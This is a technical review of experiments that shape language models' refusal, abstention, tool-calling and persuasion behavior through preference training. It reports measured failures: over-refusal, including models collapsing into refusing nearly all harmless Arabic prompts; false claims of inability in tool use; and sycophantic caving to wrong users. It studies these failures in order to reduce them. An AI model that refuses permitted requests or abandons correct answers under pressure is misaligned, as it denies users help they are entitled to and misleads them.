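Song and colleagues support their view of refusal errors by citing drops in the refusal score of 2.79 points on ASQA, 0.46 on QAMPARI and 2.03 on ELI5. Only the ASQA figure matches the refusal scores in their results. The other two match the drops in the overall Trust-Score. The refusal score fell by 0.48 points on QAMPARI and rose by 0.78 on ELI5.

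The classes may look alike because they overlap. The answer and citation errors add up to 37,031 but occur in only 19,132 responses, an average of nearly two per response. Removing every response with a citation error therefore also removes many inaccurate answers. The refusal class has a different problem. It contains two opposite failures, so removing it takes away both the pressure to refuse more and the pressure to refuse less, and the result cannot show the separate effect of each.

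Dataset size is another possible explanation. Song and colleagues say they omitted the data for a class but don't mention replacing it, so the reduced datasets were presumably smaller and moved the model less from its starting point. In a separate run, they trained on only the most severe quarter of the candidates, instead of half, and the model answered 71.3% of the ASQA questions, about 40% of the way back from the full-data result to SFT. The ablated models went at least 80% of the way back, so size alone probably doesn't explain the whole effect. However, no run checked this by removing a random selection of pairs of the same size as each class.

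The full dataset did not clearly make the model better at deciding when to answer, either. Compared with SFT, DPO cut unsupported answers from 63.3% to 44.7% of unanswerable questions, but it raised needless refusals from 10.5% to 23.3% of answerable ones. In the worked model of the previous section, better discrimination widens the gap between the log-odds of answering the two kinds of question. Here the gap narrowed from 1.60 to 1.41, a change small enough to be sampling error. The refusal score still rose, from 63.4 to 66.1, because the extra correct refusals raised it more than the needless ones lowered it. The better citation score may be a real gain, although it covers 619 answers instead of 760.

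### Leaving out every unanswerable question

In a second experiment, Song and colleagues removed all unanswerable questions from the training set, which had a much larger effect. Both LLaMA-2-7b and LLaMA-3-8b then answered every ASQA question, so both had a refusal score of 39.15, the value for any model that never refuses. The Trust-Score fell from 67.5 to 56.1 for LLaMA-2-7b and from 69.2 to 59.0 for LLaMA-3-8b.

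This removed one kind of rejected response from the training data. It also removed every example in which refusing was correct, because the right response to an unanswerable question is a refusal.

That difference may explain an apparent contradiction between the two experiments. Every bad response to an unanswerable question is an unsupported answer, so leaving out the refusal class should also have removed the unanswerable questions from the preference pairs. Yet the model in that run still refused 21% of the test questions. It had probably learned to refuse during SFT, or from unaugmented examples that stayed in the data, while the models in the second experiment had no such examples at any stage. If so, the collapse shows how much a model needs examples of correct refusals, but little about what it learns from rejected over-answers.

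### When2Call: four behaviors for a model with tools

A tool-calling model receives descriptions of software functions along with the user's question. It can respond with a structured request, the tool call, which another program carries out. Ross and colleagues consider four possible behaviors:

- answering directly, without a tool;
- calling a tool;
- asking a follow-up question, when the user has left out something the tool requires;
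- admitting inability, when no available tool can do the job.

Suppose the model can look up student records but not grades. If someone asks for a student's grades, it should say that it can't retrieve them. Every question in the dataset needs live information, a database or some other tool, so a direct answer is always wrong.

Ross and colleagues started from existing tool-calling datasets and used the language model Mixtral 8x22B to make three versions of each suitable question. In the first, the original tool call is correct. In the second, Mixtral removed a required detail, so a model should ask for it. The third is a related question that the tools cannot answer. Mixtral also wrote responses showing the wrong behaviors, which served as the rejected responses for each prompt.

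For preference training, they used 4,500 questions that call for a tool, 3,000 that call for a follow-up and 3,000 that call for admitting inability. They included more tool questions to keep the model from becoming too cautious. For each question, they picked the rejected response at random, with equal probability, from the three wrong behaviors.

A model trained on those pairs learns whether to call a tool but not how to call it well, because no pair contrasts a chosen tool call with a worse one. So Ross and colleagues added pairs in which both responses are tool calls. They corrupted the rejected call by removing required details, changing values or, where the correct response had several calls, dropping some of them. They combined the two sets in a 1:1 ratio.

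If the 10,500 questions above make up the first half of the data, the expected rejected mix is as follows. (They can hardly be the whole of it, since half of 10,500 is already more than the 4,500 tool questions.)

| Rejected response | Expected pairs | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted tool call | 10,500 | 50.0 |
| Direct answer | 3,500 | 16.7 |
| Misplaced follow-up question | 2,500 | 11.9 |
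| Mistaken claim of inability | 2,500 | 11.9 |
| Unneeded tool call | 2,000 | 9.5 |

Unneeded tool calls, a main problem in existing models, make up less than a tenth of the rejected responses. The data has 4,500 pairs that favor a tool call over some other behavior and only 2,000 that favor the reverse. In the simple worked model, such a mix would make the language model more likely to call tools.

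### Reward-aware preference optimization

Ross and colleagues trained on these pairs with reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), which NVIDIA had described in its 2024 technical report on the Nemotron-4 340B model. DPO always gains by widening the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, however wide it already is. RPO instead gives each pair a target that depends on how much better the chosen response is:

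$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}}=D\big[\sigma(\eta\,\Delta r)\,\big\|\,\sigma(\beta m)\big]$$

Here $m$ is the pair's margin, as in the DPO gradient, and $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two responses' rewards. The constant $\eta$ sets the scale of the targets. $D$ is the relative entropy between two yes-or-no probabilities. It is zero when they are equal and grows as they diverge, so the loss is lowest when $\beta m=\eta\,\Delta r$.

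In the gradient, the factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ becomes $\sigma(\eta\,\Delta r)-\sigma(\beta m)$. At the start of training, this factor is 0.23 for a pair with a target of 1 and 0.48 for a pair with a target of 4, compared with 0.5 for every pair under DPO. The factor falls to zero when the margin reaches its target and turns negative beyond it.

Developers can also use RPO to weight the kinds of rejected response, besides changing how often each appears. For example, they could give an unneeded tool call a larger target than an unneeded question. Ross and colleagues don't report reward values for the different behaviors, so it is unclear whether they did this. If every pair had the same target, RPO would act like DPO with a built-in stopping point.

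### What happened to the tool-calling models

The experiments used versions of NVIDIA's Mistral-NeMo-Minitron with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The baseline was SFT on existing tool-calling data. One alternative added When2Call examples to the SFT data, and the other applied RPO to the baseline.

The researchers scored When2Call in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, they gave the model four fixed responses and counted the one it gave the highest probability as its choice. In the other, the model wrote its own response and GPT-4-Turbo classified it. They also used the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. BFCL's irrelevance test checks whether the model calls nothing when no tool fits.

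| Model and training | When2Call F1, multiple choice | When2Call F1, judge | Correct tool calls, BFCL (%) | Irrelevance, BFCL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B baseline | 29.7 | 27.9 | 57.9 | 41.1 |
| 4B SFT with When2Call | 48.1 | 48.6 | 51.7 | 67.5 |
| 4B RPO | 51.0 | 64.3 | 54.0 | 77.4 |
| 8B baseline | 31.9 | 34.8 | 62.2 | 36.3 |
| 8B SFT with When2Call | 49.4 | 57.1 | 57.5 | 61.0 |
| 8B RPO | 52.4 | 66.1 | 62.5 | 78.1 |

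On BFCL, preference training gave better results than SFT on both correct tool calling and irrelevance. Compared with its baseline, the 4B model lost 3.9 points on correct tool calling and gained 36.3 on irrelevance. The 8B model lost nothing on correct tool calling and gained 41.8 points on irrelevance.

When2Call's own test gives a less favorable picture of the 8B model. Ross and colleagues published its choices for each type of question, from which these percentages follow:

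| Multiple-choice result for the 8B model (%) | Baseline | SFT with When2Call | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a tool when it should | 97.4 | 88.3 | 76.6 |
| Asks a follow-up question when it should | 27.1 | 70.8 | 64.1 |
| Admits inability when it should | 16.8 | 40.2 | 65.6 |
| Calls a tool when it should not | 54.1 | 24.0 | 15.5 |
| Claims inability when it should not | 1.1 | 1.0 | 10.4 |

Here the RPO model missed nearly a quarter of the correct tool calls, while the baseline missed fewer than 3%. The RPO model also wrongly claimed to be unable to help about ten times as often as either of the other models. It did worse than SFT on tool calls and follow-up questions, and its advantage over SFT came from admitting more often that it was unable to help.

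The same log-odds comparison as before separates how ready a model is to call tools from how well it can tell when a call is right. The gap between the two kinds of question in the log-odds of calling a tool was 3.4 for the baseline and 2.9 for the RPO model. On this test, training made the model less ready to call tools and no better at telling when a call was right. But it got better at choosing what to do instead. When the model correctly avoided a tool call, it chose the right alternative 47% of the time at baseline, 71% after SFT and 77% after RPO.

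The two tests may disagree because mismatched tools are easier to recognize in BFCL, where they often have nothing to do with the question, than in When2Call, where they are deliberately chosen to be closely related to it. The worked model predicts this pattern, since preference pairs improve separation most where the model already represents the two cases very differently. The scoring also differs. BFCL scores the call a model writes, whereas the multiple-choice test compares the probabilities of fixed texts, and training on When2Call changes how probable its particular phrasings are.

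It is unclear why the 8B model called fewer tools after training on a mix in which more pairs favored tool calls than opposed them. The corrupted calls could be responsible. In *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025), running DPO on correct and incorrect tool calls that differed by only a few tokens lowered the probability of both. If RPO had the same effect here, the pairs with corrupted calls, which make up half of the dataset, would have made tool calls in general less likely, even though Ross and colleagues added them to protect tool calling. A run without these pairs would test this.

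### How far the two scoring methods agree

The three kinds of training rank in the same order under both scoring methods, but the gaps between them differ in size. For the 4B model, RPO leads SFT by 2.9 points when scored by multiple choice and by 15.7 points when scored by the judge. Ross and colleagues suggest that multiple choice underestimates models trained on When2Call, because those models have learned particular ways of phrasing a follow-up question or an admission of inability. They recommend the judge for such models where it is affordable.

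But the two columns may not be on the same scale. The multiple-choice score averages one F1 value for each of the four behaviors. Direct answers are never correct, so their F1 is always zero and the highest possible score is 75. When scored by the judge, GPT-4o had an F1 of 61.3 and an accuracy of 61.3%. At that accuracy, an average over four behaviors could not exceed about 57, so GPT-4o's score must leave out direct answers. If the judge's scores for the trained models also leave them out, the fair comparison for the 8B RPO model is 69.9 by multiple choice against 66.1 by the judge, and the supposed underestimate disappears. The judge also scored responses to only 300 questions, compared with 3,652 for multiple choice, and could misclassify some of them.

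Direct answers appear in the training data only as rejected responses, so a model might learn to avoid them even for questions it could easily answer. Neither version can detect this side effect because When2Call contains no such questions.

### Why the gain over SFT is hard to attribute

Besides using rejected responses, the RPO run differed from the SFT run in its mix of questions and its training stages. The When2Call data for SFT had 2,000 questions of each type. The preference data had 50% more questions that call for a tool than questions of either other type, and the corrupted pairs added many more chosen tool calls. The SFT run included the When2Call examples in a larger mixture, while the RPO run used them in a separate stage after SFT on other tool-calling data. Any of these differences could have helped preserve correct tool calling.

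A fairer comparison would train both models on the same prompts and chosen responses in the same order, and give the rejected responses to only one of them. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) ran such a comparison in *Small agents should know what their tools do*. They built a simulated office where a model manages email, a calendar and tasks, and defined 19 kinds of bad action, such as repeating a write, guessing missing information, or deleting something without the user's approval. Because the simulator can replay every action, they could check many mistakes without a human or AI judge.

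They first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by SFT. A control model then continued SFT for 300 steps, while three others trained on the same amount of positive data with an added penalty on the bad actions. One of the three used DPO, and the other two used methods that directly lower the probability of the bad action. None of them beat the control on any test of unfamiliar tasks. Without the control, any improvement during those 300 steps could have been mistaken for a benefit of the rejected responses.

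This result is hard to reconcile with the coding experiments of Cai and colleagues, in which changing only the rejected programs raised the pass rate, and with the suggestion in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* that rejected responses may help DPO generalize better than SFT. However, the training in the simulated office was short, with at most 400 pairs for each kind of mistake. It also started from a model that already completed 99% of familiar tasks, though its 81% success rate on the harder test left room for improvement.

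### Other attempts to control the kind of error

Kovalenko and Redchych also trained one model to avoid only needless refusals and another to avoid all the other mistakes in their pairs. This comes closer to varying one kind of mistake at a time than the Trust-Align ablation does, because refusals don't overlap with the other kinds, but it still treats 17 mistakes as a single group.

Other researchers have controlled the mix of rejected responses for different purposes. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) concerns models that compare two narratives and extract what the narratives share or where they conflict. The rejected responses omit an item, add a false one or replace a correct one. These errors naturally occur at uneven rates, so the researchers set a target share for each to keep the most common one from dominating the dataset. They also kept the rejected responses close to the correct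 ones by filtering a weaker model's mistakes or making small changes to the correct extraction.

*SeaPO* (2025) provides some evidence that the choice of error matters. It prompted models to insert particular types of error into responses and used the results as rejected responses. Training on these targeted errors worked better than training on randomly inserted ones. Major errors also helped more than errors of other severities, while critical errors brought almost no improvement. The comparison with random errors treats the targeted errors as a group, so it does not isolate the effect of each type.

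In reinforcement learning, researchers can run a related experiment by removing one part of the reward at a time. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on When2Call from 69.4% to 80.8%. Removing the reward for correct answers lowered this to 79.0%, and removing the reward for correct formatting lowered it to 75.9%. Removing the reward for choosing the right type of action lowered it to 72.5% and made the model worse at deciding when not to call a tool. The parts of the reward had clearly different effects, unlike the error classes in Trust-Align, perhaps because each part measured a separate property of the response.

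Kovalenko and Redchych found equally specific effects when they changed the chosen examples. Some public tool-use datasets include stock refusals among their correct responses. Training on a mixture that included these refusals cut the model's accuracy on one part of BFCL from 88.0% to 31.4%, even though the model performed almost perfectly in the simulated office. Filtering out the refusals and limiting other examples without a tool call brought accuracy back up to 84.8%.

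They then tried to teach the model when to decline. Examples where the necessary tool was missing did not teach it to decline requests unrelated to its tools. Examples where the tools were related to the request but couldn't fulfill it restored that ability, but the model became less reliable at asking for confirmation before irreversible actions.

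## Experiments that penalise one failure, its opposite, or both

The Trust-Align ablation removed two opposite refusal errors at once, so it could not show what happens when training rejects only one of them. A three-arm experiment can test this by training one copy of a model on pairs that reject one failure, a second on pairs that reject the opposite failure, and a third on both kinds of pair, then measuring both failure rates in every copy. Spillover occurs when rejecting one failure makes the other more common. In the worked model of refusal, it came from a shared readiness to refuse.

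### Persuasion-balanced training

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) applied this design to two opposite failures in how a model responds to pushback, caving and stubbornness. Their resist-only training targets caving, accept-only training targets stubbornness, and persuasion-balanced training (PBT) targets both.

To build the pairs, they had two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, discuss trivia questions for up to four turns. Each model first answers alone, because a model that sees its partner's answer usually copies it. After that, the model whose turn it is writes a separate reply for each of several instructions, such as to argue from logic, to appeal to emotion, to agree with its partner or never to change its answer. This produces a tree of possible conversations, in which every reply $y$ gets a score:

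$$s(y)=\text{correct}(y)+\sum_{y'\in c(y)}s(y')$$

Here $\text{correct}(y)$ is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 if it doesn't, and $c(y)$ is the set of replies that directly follow it. Suppose a model has the right answer and its partner proposes a wrong one. A reply that keeps the right answer and leads to two more right replies scores 3. A reply that accepts the wrong answer and leads to one right reply scores 1. The two form a preference pair in which the higher-scoring reply is the chosen one. When the partner has the right answer instead, the same rule usually favors the reply that switches to the partner's answer.

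Pairs that reward resisting were more common, so the researchers discarded some to give PBT equal numbers of both kinds. They trained every arm with SFT on the chosen replies and then with DPO, using three random seeds. In half of the test examples, the model starts with a right answer and is then given a wrong one. In the other half, it starts with a wrong answer and is then given a right one. The table shows how often it ends with the right answer.

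| Model and training | Keeps a right answer (%) | Adopts a right answer (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, before training | 25.3 | 65.6 | 45.4 |
| Accept-only | 20.9 | 62.6 | 41.7 |
| Resist-only | 64.7 | 22.4 | 43.5 |
| PBT | 53.0 | 59.2 | 56.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 27.1 | 59.2 | 43.2 |
| Accept-only | 27.6 | 57.4 | 42.5 |
| Resist-only | 54.7 | 19.4 | 37.1 |
| PBT | 61.7 | 60.2 | 61.0 |
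| Llama-3.1-70B, before training | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Accept-only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| Resist-only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| PBT | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

Resist-only training had severe spillover, reducing the adoption of right answers by 40 to 48 points. The evidence from accept-only training is weaker. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues write that it generally makes models better at accepting good arguments, but in these results it did so only for the 70B model, which also became 12.8 points worse at keeping right answers.

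On average, PBT did better than both one-sided arms on both failures for the two Llama models. Some of these leads are small compared with the variation between seeds. For the 8B model, for example, PBT led accept-only training by 2.8 points in adopting right answers, but the accept-only result had a standard deviation of 10.3. For Mistral, PBT scored between the one-sided arms on both failures.

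Even there, PBT did better than a mix of the two one-sided models would. Using the resist-only Mistral for a random 73% of conversations and the accept-only Mistral for the rest would keep 53.0% of right answers, the same as PBT, but adopt only 33.1% of the right answers offered, compared with PBT's 59.2%. A model that changes its answer at a fixed rate, whoever is right, averages 50% across the two measures. Both smaller models averaged less than that before training, and PBT raised all three models above it.

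The one-sided arms may exaggerate the spillover, though. Some resist-only runs produced models that refused to answer at all. The resist-only 70B model got 43.9% of a set of trivia questions right before its answers were challenged, compared with 73.1% for the original, so stubbornness was not its only problem. The researchers also chose each one-sided model's final checkpoint using only examples of the failure it was trained against, so they did not screen out checkpoints that did badly on the opposite failure.

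The resist-only models would have scored best if only resistance had been tested. In one resistance test, an adversary argues for a false claim over several rounds. The 70B model adopted the claim 60.8% of the time before training, 15.1% after resist-only training and 22.7% after PBT. For Mistral, the rates were 44.0%, 17.1% and 41.8%, in the same order.

To find out how a PBT model decides when to change its answer, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the 8B model's decisions. It predicted 96% of them. A regression using only the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the proposed one did almost as well. Once these were accounted for, whether the proposed answer was correct made no significant difference. This may explain why combining the two kinds of training pair worked. A model can satisfy every resist-only pair by never changing its answer, but to satisfy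 both kinds it needs some way to tell them apart, such as comparing the two answers' probabilities. The method should therefore work only as well as those probabilities indicate which answer is correct.

### Two models working as a team

The same study paired the 70B model with an untrained 8B model and had them discuss 1,000 trivia questions. Each model answered alone, and the one that went first was then the first to respond to the other's answer. When neither model was trained, the team did well if the 8B model went first, but when the 70B model went first, the 8B model made it perform worse.

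The researchers measured the gap between the two orders as a share of the difference between the models' solo accuracies. This share was 82.1% for the untrained pair, 50.8% when the 70B model had accept-only training, and 17.8% when it had PBT. They left out the resist-only team because its 70B model had become less accurate than the 8B one. PBT also raised the team's average accuracy from 71.7% to about 74%.

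On commonsense questions from another dataset, PBT reduced the gap between the two orders from 5.3 points to 0.8. It did this by raising the team's accuracy in the worse order, while accuracy in the better order stayed at 78.5%.

### A less favorable result for combined training

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on four models and four datasets. Its "anti-pressure" pairs reward keeping a right answer when the user merely pushes back, and its "updating" pairs reward correcting a wrong answer when the user supplies a supporting passage. A joint arm used both kinds of pair.

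The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points. The first figure in each cell is the change in how often the model gave up right answers under pressure, so lower is better. The second is the change in how often it corrected wrong answers when given evidence, so higher is better.

| Dataset | Anti-pressure | Updating | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −26.6 / +0.1 | +20.7 / +7.8 | −20.8 / +11.9 |
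| PopQA (obscure facts) | −41.9 / +9.6 | −26.4 / +11.5 | −46.9 / +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER (fact checking) | −32.9 / −53.7 | +4.2 / −12.5 | −26.4 / +0.9 |
| AQuA (mathematics) | −25.9 / −18.3 | +11.7 / +15.0 | +11.1 / +7.3 |

The trade-off between the two failures depended on the dataset. On PopQA, every arm improved both behaviors, and joint training did better than either one-sided arm. On EX-FEVER, training the model to resist pressure nearly destroyed its ability to use evidence, and joint training prevented this. On AQuA, the results of joint training fell between those of the one-sided arms, and the model became more likely to give in to pressure than it was before training.

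Results were similarly mixed for the other models. Across Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B on all four datasets, joint training beat both one-sided arms on both measures in three of 12 cases and fell between them on both in four. In the other five, its rank differed between the two measures. Anti-pressure training made Qwen give in more often on every dataset. Before training, Qwen gave in only 17.1% of the time on average, and Ma and colleagues built the training pairs from each model's own behavior, so Qwen may have had too few examples of giving in to learn from.

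The arms also had different numbers of pairs, so they differed in more than balance. The supplied passages always supported the right answer, so a model could do well by trusting anything presented as a reference note. That shortcut would not work in the PBT test, where partners argue for both right and wrong answers.

Training on the chosen responses alone produced the same kind of trade-off, so rejected responses are not necessary for spillover. Ma and colleagues suggest that the two behaviors share internal mechanisms. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons most involved in each behavior were the same. However, they identified these neurons by comparing the model's activity after a second message with its activity without one, so some of the overlap may reflect only the presence of that message.

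### Balanced pairs with a sham control

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, used balanced pairs, which penalise both failures, and had no arms that penalised only one. In each prompt, a user proposes an answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is correct. If the answer is wrong, the chosen response disagrees and corrects it, and the rejected response agrees. If the answer is right, the chosen response agrees and the rejected one disagrees.

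The data has equal numbers of right and wrong users, so a model that always disagrees with the user fails on half the pairs. If every user were wrong, always disagreeing would satisfy every pair. Pandey reports using 1,000 training pairs, but the stated range covers 1,000 questions with two pairs each, which would give 2,000.

After DPO, the rate of agreeing with wrong users fell from 28% to 2% for Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% for Gemma-2-2B. Pandey gives no rate of wrongly disagreeing with users who were right, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from a general tendency to disagree. That rate is easy to measure. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes a test in which the user tentatively suggests the right answer to each of 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly. With the paper's proposed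 method, models accepted between 64.8% and 79.6% of these corrections.

Pandey also trained a sham arm on the same prompts for the same number of steps, but with the chosen and rejected labels shuffled at random so that there was no consistent preference to learn. A change in both arms could come from further training or from familiarity with the format, while a change only in the real arm suggests that the preferences caused it.

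Pandey used this control to study a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. Pandey trained the probe to recognize when a user was wrong, then tested how well it recognized false statements in general. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe's score for Mistral went from 0.844 to 0.836 after the real training and to 0.843 after the sham. For Gemma, it went from 0.674 to 0.648 after the real training and to 0.676 after the sham. The models' behavior changed much more than this internal signal did. But a sham arm has no preferred direction, so it cannot show the effect of one-sided pairs.

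### "I don't know" as both a chosen and a rejected response

The DB3 team used the same balancing idea in its system for a 2025 competition run by Meta, where the team came first in one task and second in two others. The system answers questions about images, many of them from wearable cameras. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses a point.

In *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) call a question answerable if their current system can answer it correctly. For answerable questions, their DPO pairs rank the correct answer above "I don't know". For unanswerable ones, they rank "I don't know" above an invented answer. As with Pandey's pairs, a model that always answers or always says "I don't know" fails on one of the two sets. The labels become outdated as the system improves.

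The team also used reinforcement learning with a reward of $k$ for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $kp-(1-p)$, so answering is better than abstaining when $p>1/(1+k)$. With the competition's scoring, $k=1$ and the threshold is 50%. Setting $k=3$ would lower it to 25%. Developers can therefore set the trade-off between wrong answers and needless abstentions explicitly through $k$, whereas in DPO they can influence it only indirectly, for example through the mix of pairs.

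The competition result is weak evidence about the pairs themselves. Xia and colleagues describe this training as highly unstable, and they selected and combined checkpoints from many runs. They had no arm that penalised only one failure, and they did not report the two failure rates separately.

### Overcorrection in image descriptions

Models that describe images often mention objects that usually belong in a scene but are missing from it, such as a sink in a kitchen. *HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provokes this error by masking an object in a photograph and leaving the rest of the scene intact. Its main method pairs an accurate sentence about the edited image with one that mentions the missing object. This reduced the share of descriptions with invented objects from 52.7% to 4.0% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-v1.5, with little or no loss in performance on general tests.

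Another experiment used a variant that compares images instead of responses, making a description more probable for the original photograph than for the edited one. Suppose the description mentions a sink, a stove and a window, and the edit removes only the sink. Training then makes the whole description less likely for the edited image, although the stove and the window are still there.

Adding these image comparisons to an existing preference dataset reduced the share of descriptions with invented objects from 5.5% to 1.5%. On images edited to provoke the error, the share fell from 38.8% to 8.6%. However, scores on four general tests fell by 0.4 to 1.4 points. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to overcorrection, with the model giving shorter, more cautious descriptions to avoid being wrong. That is plausible, but they did not measure how long the descriptions were or how many visible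 objects the model left out.

### Changing only the rejected response

In most of these experiments, the arms differ in their prompts and chosen responses as well as their rejected responses. Chen, Shen and Tang (2026), in *Rolling With Resistance*, came closest to changing only the rejected failure. They studied motivational interviewing, a counseling style for helping people change habits such as heavy drinking. When a client argues against changing, a counselor can fail by dropping the subject (capitulation) or by lecturing the client (confrontation). Their three DPO datasets share chosen responses, but the rejected responses show capitulation in one, confrontation in another and an even mix of the two in the third.

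An AI judge compared each trained model's responses with the original's on two questions: which better kept the session's goal in view, and which better respected the client's autonomy. A win rate of 0.50 means no difference. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Training | Goal persistence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Reject capitulation | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Reject both | 0.42 | 0.58 |
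| Reject confrontation | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Imitate the chosen responses (SFT) | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Instruction only, no training | 0.45 | 0.81 |

Rejecting confrontation made the model more respectful but less persistent, while rejecting capitulation changed little. Chen and colleagues attribute the lack of change to how rarely the original model capitulated, in 8.5% of sampled responses compared with 35% for confrontation. However, SFT on the chosen responses alone lowered persistence more than any DPO arm did, so the chosen responses may have lowered persistence in the capitulation arm while rejecting capitulation raised it, leaving little net change. If so, the chosen responses may also account for some of the lost persistence in the confrontation arm.

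The judge is an imperfect measure. Three trained human coders agreed only weakly with one another about persistence, although their majority verdict matched the judge's in 76% of the comparisons that had a winner.

### From three arms to a frontier

In the counseling experiment, the even mix lies between the one-sided arms. Chen and colleagues also tried other mixes and found that persistence fell steadily as respect for autonomy rose. They call this curve a frontier and conclude that no mix improved respect without reducing persistence.

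But the untrained model with an added instruction scored higher on both measures than the arms that rejected confrontation or both failures. Its lead in respect for autonomy is large, but its lead in persistence is within the margin of error. The curve therefore shows how this training recipe responds to the mix, and better combinations of scores were attainable without training. The recipe's scores also depend on DPO's $\beta$. With confrontation as the only rejected failure, reducing $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.05 moved the model from 0.40 and 0.61 to 0.26 and 0.73, well beyond the end of the curve.

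Three arms give even less information about the shape of a frontier. They provide one point for each one-sided dataset and one for a single combination, and many different curves could pass through or above those points. PBT's Mistral model, trained on an equal mix of resisting and accepting pairs, kept fewer right answers than the resist-only model and adopted fewer than the accept-only one. A model trained on a somewhat larger share of resisting pairs might have kept as many right answers as the resist-only model while still adopting far more, but only further training runs could establish that.

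## Experiments that vary the mix in refusal training

Refusals are easier to recognize than persistence or respect in a counselor, so researchers can measure both failure rates on far more prompts and models. In August 2026, Zbib and colleagues reported 130 training runs on five models that can answer in Arabic. ALLaM and Fanar specialize in Arabic, while Llama-3-8B and the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 are multilingual. The researchers measured B, the refusal rate on harmless prompts, and H, the refusal rate on harmful prompts, using about 12,000 human-written test prompts that did not appear in the training data.

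### Training on refusals alone

The refusal-only SFT runs described earlier used Arabic translations of harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful requests. Each training step used 32 examples. The table gives B/H in percent.

| Model | Before training | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 | Step 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 19.3/86.0 | 30.0/92.3 | 99.9/100 | 100/100 | 99.9/100 |
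| Fanar | 29.2/74.6 | 46.3/87.5 | 96.0/99.9 | 96.2/100 | 96.8/100 |
| Llama | 10.4/79.9 | 26.5/92.7 | 100/100 | 100/100 | 100/100 |
| Qwen 3B | 9.5/71.0 | 9.5/72.3 | 15.7/85.2 | 23.4/90.1 | 82.8/100 |
| Qwen 7B | 8.2/70.0 | 9.4/74.2 | 18.4/92.0 | 38.6/98.0 | 85.4/99.8 |

The collapse took only 320 examples in ALLaM, Fanar and Llama. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports a similar collapse in six models, each trained separately on five kinds of harm, with about 700 refusals per kind. After training, the models refused 93% to 100% of harmful prompts and 18.6% to 99.2% of harmless ones.

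In Qwen 7B and Llama, helpful examples kept longer training from ending in blanket refusal, but the balance was no better than early stopping would have given. At step 10, before the collapse, Qwen 7B had a B of 18.4 and an H of 92.0. A full run on a mixture of 95% helpful answers and 5% refusals brought it to 18.8 and 92.0. Llama at step 5, also before the collapse, was within a point of its mixture result on both rates. ALLaM benefited much more from the helpful examples. Its B was 30.0 at step 5 and 17.7 after training on the mixture, with almost the same H.

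### Varying the share of refusals

Zbib and colleagues then varied the ratio of helpful answers to refusals. The table again gives B/H.

| Helpful/refusal | ALLaM | Fanar | Llama | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 19.4/86.2 | 28.8/74.7 | 10.6/79.6 | 9.5/71.1 | 8.3/69.9 |
| 70/30 | 28.1/94.7 | | 35.9/95.5 | 35.3/96.3 | 30.6/96.0 |
| 75/25 | 27.7/94.4 | 14.9/88.2 | | | |
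| 80/20 | 25.8/94.7 | 13.3/86.8 | 34.9/96.2 | 32.4/95.8 | 27.8/95.8 |
| 85/15 | 24.1/94.3 | 13.9/86.0 | | | |
| 90/10 | 24.3/94.8 | 11.3/84.1 | | | |
| 95/5 | 17.7/92.4 | 8.6/79.0 | 26.1/93.5 | 22.6/92.0 | 18.8/92.0 |

Even with 5% refusals, B more than doubled in the three multilingual models. Fanar's B fell at every ratio, probably because it started out refusing so many harmless prompts, but its H at 95/5 was only 79.0. Within each model, the log-odds gap between harmful and harmless prompts varied by less than 0.3 across the ratios, so the ratio mainly changed how readily the model refused, much as in the worked model.

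Zbib and colleagues make no causal claim about the ratios. They tested six mixtures on ALLaM, five on Fanar and three on each of the other models. They did not equalize the amount of training, and no record survives of how many examples each mixture contained. The stopping point alone can matter more than the ratio. On the 70/30 mixture, ALLaM's B fell from 39.9 at step 50 to 19.5 at step 200, while H stayed above 92.

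The researchers also tried four ways of ordering the training file, such as putting all the helpful examples first, but they treat this comparison as a null result because the software reshuffled the examples by default. The runs can still serve as rough repeats. ALLaM's five runs at 80/20 had B values from 12.2 to 25.8, a wider spread than the difference between its 70/30 and 95/5 results. The effect of the ratio is more credible for Llama and the two Qwen models, because every 95/5 run had a lower B than every 80/20 run.

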